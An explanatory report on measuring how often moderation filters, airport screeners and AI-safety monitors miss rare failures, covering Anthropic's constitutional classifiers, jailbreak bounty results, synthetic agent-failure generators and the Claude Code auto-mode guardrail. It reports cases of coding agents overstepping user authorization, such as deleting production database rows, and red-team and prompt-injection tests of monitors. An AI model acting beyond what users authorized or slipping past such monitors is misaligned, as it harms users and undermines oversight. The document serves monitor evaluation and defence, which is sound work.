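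Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. Meta had also narrowed its definition of hateful conduct, so some posts that would previously have counted as misses no longer counted as violations. Even if the measured prevalence of hateful content stayed stable, people could therefore have seen more or less of it than before.

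Prevalence barely changed at first in most categories, which suggests that Meta lost little by giving up those removals. That is plausible because Meta switched off the systems that made the most mistakes, but the result is much weaker evidence about the filters it kept. The first quarter may also be too early to judge. In the Facebook study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, deleting people's comments led them to break fewer rules, and that deterrent effect could take time to wear off.

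Meta could have learned more by keeping the old thresholds for a randomly chosen group of users. These users and everyone else would have seen the same news events, and the same reviewers could have labeled samples from both groups without knowing which group each sample came from.

### Do reviewers become stricter as violations become rarer?

Reviewers' standards may also shift without any new training. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to make long series of simple judgements and gradually made one category rarer. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to judge harmless ones unethical. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the effect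 or paid them to resist it.

If moderators behave the same way, a filter's success will be harder to see. Suppose a new filter cuts violating views from 0.10% to 0.05%, but moderators' standards widen so that they also count one harmless view in 2,000 as a violation. They would still report about 0.10%, and the company would conclude that the filter had achieved nothing. Retraining the filter on the moderators' labels would then teach it to remove the harmless posts too.

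This has not been shown for moderators, and other research suggests the opposite. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the dot experiment with many visual search studies, such as those of screeners who miss rare targets. In those studies, people become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. The direction of the effect may depend on whether people learn the right answer after each judgement. Reviewers who label samples of views often don't learn it, which makes their task more like the dot experiment.

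Evidence from repeated experiments is limited. *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism* (Dolan, 2022) describes a study that reported the same effect in judgements of women's body size. Clearer Thinking later reran that study with 201 participants, compared with 419 in the original. Judging body size is very different from applying a written policy, so neither version can settle the question for moderation. FORRT lists the 2018 paper as a candidate for a new replication in *Prevalence-induced concept change* and is looking for researchers to carry it out.

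Platforms can check for this drift by adding old posts whose labels are already agreed to reviewers' work. If reviewers begin to flag posts that experts had judged harmless, their definition of a violation has widened. Sampling more high-scoring posts may also help, because reviewers then see violations more often. A language model that labels each post separately isn't affected by how rare violations were in earlier posts, although a new model version or a reworded prompt can still change which posts it labels as violations.

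### What European law makes platforms publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms (at least 45 million EU users) must report every six months and break down accuracy by official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) added a standard template with fields for the accuracy, precision and recall of each type of moderation system. Platforms must also report how many users complained about a decision and how many decisions they reversed. They count complaints about a refusal to act on a user's report separately, so the complaint figures can reveal misses as well as false alarms.

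The first reports in this format cover July to December 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight platforms. The last column below is an additional calculation, explained after the table:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
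| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is almost useless for measuring what a filter misses when violations are rare. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a filter that never removes anything is 99.9% accurate. Facebook's accuracy rounded to 100% even though its systems missed almost half of the violations.

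Recall is more informative, but the platforms do not seem to have measured it on comparable data. If all three figures describe the same set of posts, they determine how many of those posts were violations:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

For TikTok this gives 96%, so nearly everything in its test data broke the rules. A random sample of posts couldn't contain that many violations, so the data seems to come from posts the company had already flagged or reviewed, which would leave out most of the violations nobody noticed. Facebook's figures imply a share of 1% or less, which is much closer to ordinary traffic. Facebook's recall of 0.52 may therefore be a more accurate measurement than TikTok's 0.938, and we can't tell from the table which company has the better filter.

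Snapchat's figures for accuracy, precision and recall can't all describe one set of posts, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least 0.88. The company may have averaged results from several systems or countries. YouTube's recall means its systems caught about one violation in 670, while its figure for advertisements is 0.9996. A gap that large probably reflects a difference in what YouTube counted, such as treating only fully automatic removals as catches.

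The template allows these differences. Platforms are asked to report recall "for automatically removed content", although removed posts don't include any that the filter missed, and the instructions for the accuracy fields don't specify how to look for misses. Platforms have to explain their choice of indicator in a separate column. The figures would be much easier to compare if platforms had to estimate misses from a random sample of posts or views and publish the sample size.

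The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. At a prevalence of 0.05%, using random samples to estimate the misses in each of the 24 languages to within 10% would take about 18 million labeled views in total.

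## Can made-up failures replace real ones?

Reviewing random samples takes a lot of time because most of the cases are harmless. An organization can avoid this search by making the failures itself, since whoever makes a case already knows its label. A synthetic failure is a harmful case that somebody has made or staged, such as a picture of a gun added to the X-ray of a suitcase, or a dangerous request that a language model wrote for practice.

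Organizations use synthetic failures to train monitors, to measure how much monitors miss, and to keep human reviewers alert. A case that works for one purpose may not work for another. A crude fake weapon can remind a bored reviewer to keep looking, but whether the reviewer spots it is a poor guide to how many real weapons they would miss.

Synthetic failures suit judged labels much better than outcome labels. A gun in a suitcase is a threat whether or not it reaches the plane, so software that adds a gun to an image of a suitcase can safely label the suitcase dangerous. But a developer who invents a patient and records a death learns nothing about which patients die, because the invented record contains only what the developer already believed.

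### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airport security has used synthetic failures for at least 20 years. Screeners check X-rays of luggage for bombs, guns and knives, which almost never appear. Threat image projection (TIP) software adds a pre-recorded X-ray of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the software added it. If it did, the screener checks the image again without the fake; otherwise, staff search the bag. The software records whether the screener caught or missed each fake.

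*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports typically add fake threats to 1% to 4% of bags. The European airport in the study added them to 2.9% of bags, using a library of about 250 objects, each X-rayed from four angles. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who catch too few fakes, and some airports also reward or penalize staff according to their scores.

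The score is the screener's recall on fake weapons. This version of TIP doesn't measure false alarms, because it records responses only for bags with a fake in them. Some fakes are also much harder to see than others, so a screener's score depends partly on luck. Buser and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million fakes shown to 728 screeners over four years to find out how many it takes for the luck to even out. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average screener caught fewer than 90%. A standard formula predicts the effect of showing k times as many:

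new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

With 200 fakes, reliability rises to 0.82. Testing experts recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person tested. Reaching 0.9 takes about 390 fakes, which means screening more than 13,000 bags at this airport's rate.

A screener's score on fictional threats can be reliable without measuring how well they catch real ones. Monichetti and Snyder's *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (2000) describes the American aviation regulator's plan to compare screeners' performance on real and fictional threats. Buser and colleagues later made a similar comparison using nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better TIP scores were more likely to catch the items. Earlier evidence was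 mixed, with a 2017 study finding a modest correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another.

This result shows that TIP can help rank screeners, but not that a screener who misses 12% of fakes would miss 12% of real weapons. If everyone missed real weapons twice as often as fake ones, the better screeners would still have the better scores.

#### Can screeners tell which weapons are fake?

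In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images from their own airport. About 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common when the software added weapons to loose items in a tray (65%) than to bags (8%).

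The same researchers later measured how much some of these flaws help. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), 83 screeners searched the images for threats. They found weapons more easily when the weapons lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag, but not when the weapons seemed to pass through solid objects. The researchers calculated that the airport's miss rate on fakes would rise from 11.7% to 12.8% without the weapons at odd angles.

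That small correction covers only one visual flaw. It doesn't account for unrealistic scenarios, which could matter more because a real smuggler chooses a hiding place, while the software picks one at random. Screeners have sometimes done far worse in real tests than TIP scores would suggest. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) cites a 95% miss rate for baggage screeners. That figure comes from a different setting, so the gap can't be attributed to unrealistic fakes alone.

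### Why people miss rare targets

Airports also use TIP to make threats seem less rare. In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search artificial baggage images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Later experiments found the same effect with mammograms, road hazards and simple letters, and trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible.

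This is another way a successful monitor can make the people who work with it less accurate. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 cases, 500 of them harmful, and miss 7% of the harmful ones, or 35. A new filter then stops most harmful cases before they reach the reviewers, so only 10 of the next 1,000 are harmful. If the reviewers now miss 30% of those, three get through. The filter has clearly helped, but each harmful case that gets past it is about four times as likely as before to get past the reviewers too. Reviewers whose idea of a violation widens as violations become rarer would make the opposite mistake and flag harmless cases.

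Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, or demand more evidence before reporting a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of images. They mainly blame wandering attention.

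#### Attempts at a cure

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection of rare targets interrupted the search with a burst of images in which targets were common, and told people after each image whether they were right. It also increased false alarms.

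Other researchers showed people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, but this did not help. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target eliminated the effect, but it also meant that people flagged an item in every image, so an airport using this method would have to search every bag.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a method closer to TIP. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained one. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 images that all contained a T and pointed it out afterwards. Scattering the extra images throughout the task worked about as well as showing them in a single burst along with extra images that had no T. Neither method noticeably increased false alarms.

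The second experiment is more important for safety monitors. Students searched for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the extra images contained each letter. When all of them contained the same letter, students found more real targets of that type but no more of the other. In a third experiment, 80% of the extra images contained one letter and 20% the other. Overall detection rose from 68% to 76%, and eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the more common letter but didn't examine more shapes in total. An airport that inserts mostly images of guns could therefore improve its screeners' detection of guns without making them better at finding an unfamiliar kind of bomb.

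These experiments probably overstate the benefit for airports. In the first one, the extra images raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%, whereas TIP raises it from almost nothing to about 3%. The airport studies also don't show whether screeners who see fakes catch more real weapons than screeners who don't, since everyone in them worked with TIP. Breast screening is another reason for caution, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases did not increase the share of cancers detected compared with having two people check each image.

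### From a written policy to a working classifier

A company that trains a classifier on synthetic failures doesn't have to wait for real ones. Anthropic did this to stop people from using its language models to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Real requests of this kind are rare, and the company can't responsibly let more of them succeed to collect examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the procedure:

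1. Developers write a list of rules, called a constitution, that names harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, a harmful category might be acquiring restricted chemicals, and a harmless one might be explaining high-school chemistry.
2. A language model without the usual safety training writes questions in all of these categories. It then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each question.
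3. Another language model filters out any cases where the first one refused to cooperate.
4. Language models translate and paraphrase the remaining cases, and write simulated attempts to evade the safeguard, so that the classifier sees the same content in many forms.
5. Developers add harmless questions and answers collected from outside contractors, which helps to reduce false alarms.
6. They train one classifier to check users' questions and another to check the model's answers. The second repeatedly estimates whether the finished answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through.

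The harmless categories matter as much as the harmful ones. A classifier trained only on weapons questions and cooking recipes could learn to block all chemistry questions.

In an automated test with attacks that the classifiers had not seen in training, the protected model refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Paid testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier version, which refused far more harmless requests. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. One person or team found one in a later public contest, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, so a high refusal rate on an automated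 test does not rule out a successful attack by determined people.

#### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version. Its developers still trained it on synthetic data, but it evaluates each answer together with the question. A classifier called a probe, which uses very little compute, first examines the protected model's internal calculations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block the answer.

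The researchers compared four designs. The last column shows how many serious weaknesses human testers found. A serious weakness is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| Design | Added computing, relative to older design | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
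| Small classifier, then larger one | 28% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The final design adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model. Its refusal rate on real traffic, 0.05%, is close to its false-alarm rate because nearly all traffic is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but much of that difference can't come from the final design, since the older design's refusal rate was only 0.073% in their own comparison.

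The evidence on misses is less certain. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average. Even if the new system were no better, they would have had a 12% chance of finding at most one, assuming the attempts were independent. The bounty terms and some of the questions also changed between tests. The new system may well be stronger, and nobody found a universal jailbreak for it, but one weakness is too little data to measure the improvement precisely.

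Another test used about 7,000 exchanges written by human testers, so it checks synthetic training better than more generated data would. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe. The researchers included only testers whose exchanges Anthropic had never used for training. This suggests that some classifiers were trained on other testers' exchanges, so the result may not show what generated data can achieve alone.

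#### Changing the policy

Synthetic training data also lets a company change what a monitor blocks without waiting for new failures. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model, a deliberately broad classifier diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote the constitution with expert advice, made new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related diversions by about 85%.

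The classifier now diverts fewer people, and many of those it used to divert had asked ordinary questions about symptoms or schoolwork. Diversions would also fall if the classifier had become worse at recognizing danger. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use research questions, but the announcement does not include a miss rate.

### Generating an AI agent's mistakes

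A guardrail for AI agents has to judge a whole sequence of actions, because deleting a file can be right in one task and disastrous in another. Guardrail developers generate such sequences in several ways.

*AgentDoG* (2026) builds training examples from a classification of risks. For each example, the software selects where the risk comes from, how the agent fails and what harm follows. It then generates a task and a series of actions that fit all three, drawing on a collection of more than 10,000 tools. This ensures that rare combinations appear in the training data, but the developer sets how often they appear, and an agent's real mistakes won't occur in the same proportions.

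Other methods start with a harmless sequence and add a risk. *TRACE* (2026) describes a 2025 system that generates the harmless sequence, inserts a labeled risk of adjustable difficulty and uses another model to discard poor examples. The method in *AgentDoG2* (2026) starts with real harmless work, because long sequences invented by a model easily become unrealistic. It also generates examples in which an agent encounters a risk and handles it safely. Without them, a guardrail could learn to raise an alarm at every suspicious email, for example, even if the agent rightly ignored it.

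*StepGuard* (2026) uses pairs of sequences that begin with the same actions, then split into a safe continuation and an unsafe one. Labels on every action show the guardrail where the two differ. Training on such pairs gives the guardrail less opportunity to rely on the task's topic or the model's wording.

A guardrail can score well on examples from its own generator and poorly on someone else's. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) tested existing guardrails on a difficult class of risks that appear while an agent is still planning, and found an average recall of only 58.57%. This shows how much a guardrail's score depends on who writes the test, though it doesn't measure how often guardrails would miss real failures. Anthropic made a more direct comparison by testing Claude Code's guardrail on both real and synthetic actions.

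### Failures nobody imagined

A generator can't produce examples of a failure its developers have never considered, and adding more synthetic cases of familiar failures doesn't help with that. Similarly, Becker and colleagues' students got no better at finding the letter that never appeared in the extra images.

Developers can ask models to invent new attacks or pay outside testers to attack the system, as Anthropic did. This widens the range of cases, but a tester seeking a bounty may not behave like a criminal, and an agent can make mistakes without being attacked.

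Developers can also search real use for harm without specifying every type in advance. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude answers a user and then receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. On Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. They also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and the company used the results to improve its other classifiers.

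The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, not recall on all harmful conversations, and both systems could miss the same harmful conversations. A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for automatic blocking, which is 20 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's weapons classifier. It is more acceptable for choosing which conversations people should review. If reviewers find a new kind of misuse, developers can add it to the constitution and generate more examples.

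### Learning to recognize the generator

A classifier trained on synthetic data may also learn to detect something other than harm. If a language model wrote all the harmful examples and people wrote all the harmless ones, the classifier could score perfectly by recognizing the model's style. It would then miss harmful requests that people wrote. Screeners do something similar when they spot a fake bomb because it lies at an odd angle.

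Sharma and colleagues reduce this risk by having the same model write both the harmful and the harmless answers. But their extra harmless examples came from contractors, so the two groups may still differ in ways other than harmfulness. Starting from real work, as *AgentDoG2* does, also helps if the inserted part doesn't stand out.

Developers can test for this problem by running the classifier on harmless cases from the same generator and on similar cases written by people. If it flags many more of the generated cases, it is probably responding to their style. Developers should also test it on harmful cases written by people who had no part in making the training data. A trial on ordinary traffic can't replace this test, because a classifier that never flags anything written by people would also produce few false alarms.

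### Calibrating a synthetic miss rate

Even realistic made-up failures can give the wrong miss rate if they are easier or harder to detect than real ones. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns more generally that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

Suppose a monitor catches 950 of 1,000 synthetic failures but only 80% of real ones. Its recall on the synthetic failures is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 93.5% to 96.2%, but it misses real failures at four times the rate it misses synthetic ones. Testing it on 100,000 more synthetic failures would narrow the interval around 95% without moving the estimate closer to 80%.

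A modest number of real failures is enough to reveal the problem:

| Real failures tested | Caught | 95% range for real recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49–94% |
| 25 | 20 | 61–91% |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76–84% |

Ten real failures barely rule out a recall of 95%, while 100 leave little doubt that the synthetic test was too easy.

The operator can also use the real cases to correct later synthetic results. The monitor misses 20% of real failures and 5% of synthetic ones, so its real miss rate is four times its synthetic rate. If a new version misses 3% of the same synthetic cases, it might miss about 12% of real ones. Because the ratio was estimated from only 100 real failures, the plausible range for the new version's real miss rate is roughly 8% to 17%. The ratio may also change, particularly if developers trained the new version on cases from the same generator. The new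 version would then improve more on synthetic failures than on real ones, and the operator would need to test it on real cases again.

A better correction looks at why the two figures differ. Suppose the monitor catches every obvious failure and 60% of subtle ones. Only one in eight of the synthetic failures is subtle, so recall is 95%. Half of the real failures are subtle, so recall is 80%:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%

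The operator can generate another 1,000 subtle failures to measure the 60% precisely, then use the 100 real failures to estimate what share are subtle. This gives a recall of 80% with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 8 from counting how many of the 100 the monitor caught. Counting alone would need about 400 real failures to reach the same precision.

The calculation works only if synthetic and real failures of the same type are equally hard to detect. The operator can check this with the same 100 cases. If 50 of them are subtle, the monitor should catch about 30. If it catches only 15, the real subtle failures are harder to detect than the synthetic ones. The operator should then divide the failures into narrower types or make better synthetic examples.

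The real failures must also come from a search that doesn't depend on the monitor's decisions, such as a platform's random samples or a bank's randomly released payments. Airports use covert tests, in which someone posing as a smuggler carries real objects. Buser and colleagues had only about 2.5 covert tests per screener, far too few to judge individuals, but the combined results were enough to show that screeners' scores on 1.2 million fake weapons were related to how well they caught real ones.

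## How are AI agent guardrails tested when real failures are few?

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to do something outside the language model, such as read a file, run a command or send a message. A program carries out each call and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. OpenAI describes coding agents as systems that can review collections of code, run commands and use development tools on their own. A guardrail for such an agent is often a classifier that allows or blocks each call before it runs.

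An engineer can usually still judge a blocked call from the log, but developers have few failures to test with for other reasons. Agents rarely attempt anything seriously harmful, and each improvement to the agent makes such attempts rarer. Someone also has to notice and record the attempts that do occur.

### Learning from a person who intervenes

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues measured this shortage in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched an agent learn to play Atari video games and blocked any move that would cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe. In the tennis game Pong, for example, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen. The system recorded every move and whether the person had blocked it. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions, and it took over from the person after about four and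 a half hours.

Each intervention prevented a catastrophe and produced a label, so the Blocker could learn without a catastrophe happening. It stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where catastrophes were more varied, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001 but never reached zero. An earlier Road Runner Blocker had let through 20 times as many, until the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its 20,000 training labels.

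The amount of human work depended mainly on how often the agent attempted a catastrophe:

human time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds to label each observation, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe. The Blocker needed 120 catastrophes, so labeling took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of nonstop labeling, or about 330 eight-hour shifts. Saunders and colleagues point out that an agent that learns faster can therefore increase the human time needed to train its monitor. They suggest using agents that explore aggressively at first, so that the person sees many attempted catastrophes early.

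The agents also needed failures to learn from. For comparison, the researchers penalized some agents for catastrophes without blocking the catastrophes, and these agents never stopped causing them. The researchers concluded that this happened in Pong because agents gradually forgot how to avoid catastrophes after going a while without causing one, and had to cause another to relearn.

A guardrail built on a language model needs far fewer training examples, because the model can follow written rules. The classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works from a prompt with more than 20 rules about what to block. Its developers need real failures mainly to measure how often it is wrong.

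### Two stages and three test sets

Anthropic introduced this classifier in March 2026 as part of a Claude Code setting called auto mode. Claude Code previously asked users to approve each command or file change unless they turned the requests off. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of the requests, and over time many stopped paying close attention.

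In auto mode, an action goes through up to three steps:

1. Tools that only read or search run immediately. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review those later.
2. A fast classifier gives a yes-or-no answer on everything else, including commands and web requests. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
3. If the fast classifier flags the action, a second stage receives the same information and reasons step by step before making the final decision.

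The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls, so neither a persuasive but wrong explanation nor malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page can influence its decision. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, control returns to the user.

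Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The "overeager" actions are real cases in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized.

| Test set | Cases | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary actions | 10,000 | False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

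The second stage makes the guardrail practical by cutting false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions, but the guardrail then misses about two and a half times as many real overeager actions.

Anthropic has much better evidence about false alarms than about misses. With 40 false alarms among 10,000 actions, the 95% range for the false-alarm rate is 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 failures, about nine of which were missed, so its 95% range is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic would need about 600 real failures to measure such a rate to within 3 percentage points.

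The first-stage figure of 6.6% can't be a simple count of misses, because three out of 52 would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. If so, the 17% could also be an average. Repeating the test reduces the noise from these varying answers, but it doesn't make up for having only 52 cases.

The classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic leaks, a third of its miss rate for real overeager actions. This gap shows that 5.7% would be a misleading estimate of the guardrail's overall miss rate, but it doesn't prove that synthetic failures are easier to catch, because the two sets cover different dangers.

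In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Judging consent also makes labeling harder for people, because a reviewer can see from a log that a command deletes a branch, but sometimes only the user knows whether that was intended.

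OpenAI has had the same shortage. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that reviews actions reaching outside a restricted workspace. They write that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few of the rare, dangerous situations, so they measured recall on synthetic cases. The guardrail denied 90.3% of the overeager ones, a miss rate of 9.7%. This can't be compared with Anthropic's 17% because the cases are synthetic and the two guardrails check different actions.

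To measure false alarms, Trębacz and colleagues tested the guardrail on real requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This test assumes that every user approval was correct. If users approved some dangerous requests without reading them, a few of the guardrail's supposed false alarms were good decisions.

### Where the 52 failures came from

Anthropic collected its 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Both sources depend on a person noticing the danger, so the test set may miss dangerous actions that an employee approved by mistake and that caused no visible damage. The 52 cases may therefore include too many obvious dangers, and the true miss rate could be higher than 17%.

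Refusals may also be getting rarer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that auto mode is the default for all internal use of Claude Code, and employees cannot refuse requests they never receive. The classifier's blocks still supply examples, but only of failures it already catches. Anthropic has not reported a decline in refusals; this is an inference from how it collected the cases. Employees can still flag harm afterwards, and Anthropic has said it will keep expanding the test set.

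Outside users are also switching to auto mode. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that later versions start in auto mode on every plan.

### Is the classifier better than a person?

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with human approval. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The planted commands were synthetic failures, like the fake weapons that airport software adds to X-rays.

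The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in a full table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to the classifier would have helped little. Testers refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Using both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

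Testers also became less careful, refusing about 17% of planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had little to lose because the projects weren't their own, so people protecting their own data might do better. But real users approve 97% of requests by Anthropic's latest count, so many probably aren't checking carefully either.

The study is good evidence that the classifier spots obvious danger better than a distracted person does. It is weaker evidence of the classifier's miss rate in ordinary use, where the difficult cases are ambiguous. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

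#### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company analyze their data. A language model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions.

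These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which caused serious harm. If the systems flagged all 63 harmful manual sessions and 937 harmless ones, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions would be harmful. If they flagged all 63 harmful auto-mode sessions and 2,562 harmless ones, the rate would be 2.4%. Auto mode would look more than twice as safe, although both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions.

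Flagging might well differ between the modes. Auto-mode sessions can run longer without interruption, which gives the safety systems more to flag, and a blocked attempt might trigger a flag without causing harm. The bias could also go the other way and hide part of auto mode's benefit. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A fairer comparison would randomly assign new users a default mode and measure serious harm per session in random samples from both groups.

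### Tests by outside groups

Two other organizations tested auto mode on cases that Anthropic had not seen. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes inserting failures of varying severity into records of real agent sessions. Only the inserted failures are artificial, so the rest of each record is as messy as real work.

According to Anthropic, Apollo first shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

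Across both sets, including the attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the miss rate on the unseen set also started at 12%, halving those misses and newly missing 2% of the attacks caught earlier would bring it to about 8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to hold on unseen attacks. Anthropic warns that the attacks are more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, so the 7% does not estimate the miss rate on ordinary traffic.

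The other test covered prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to redirect an agent that reads it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each on three of Anthropic's models running in auto mode, and no attack succeeded.

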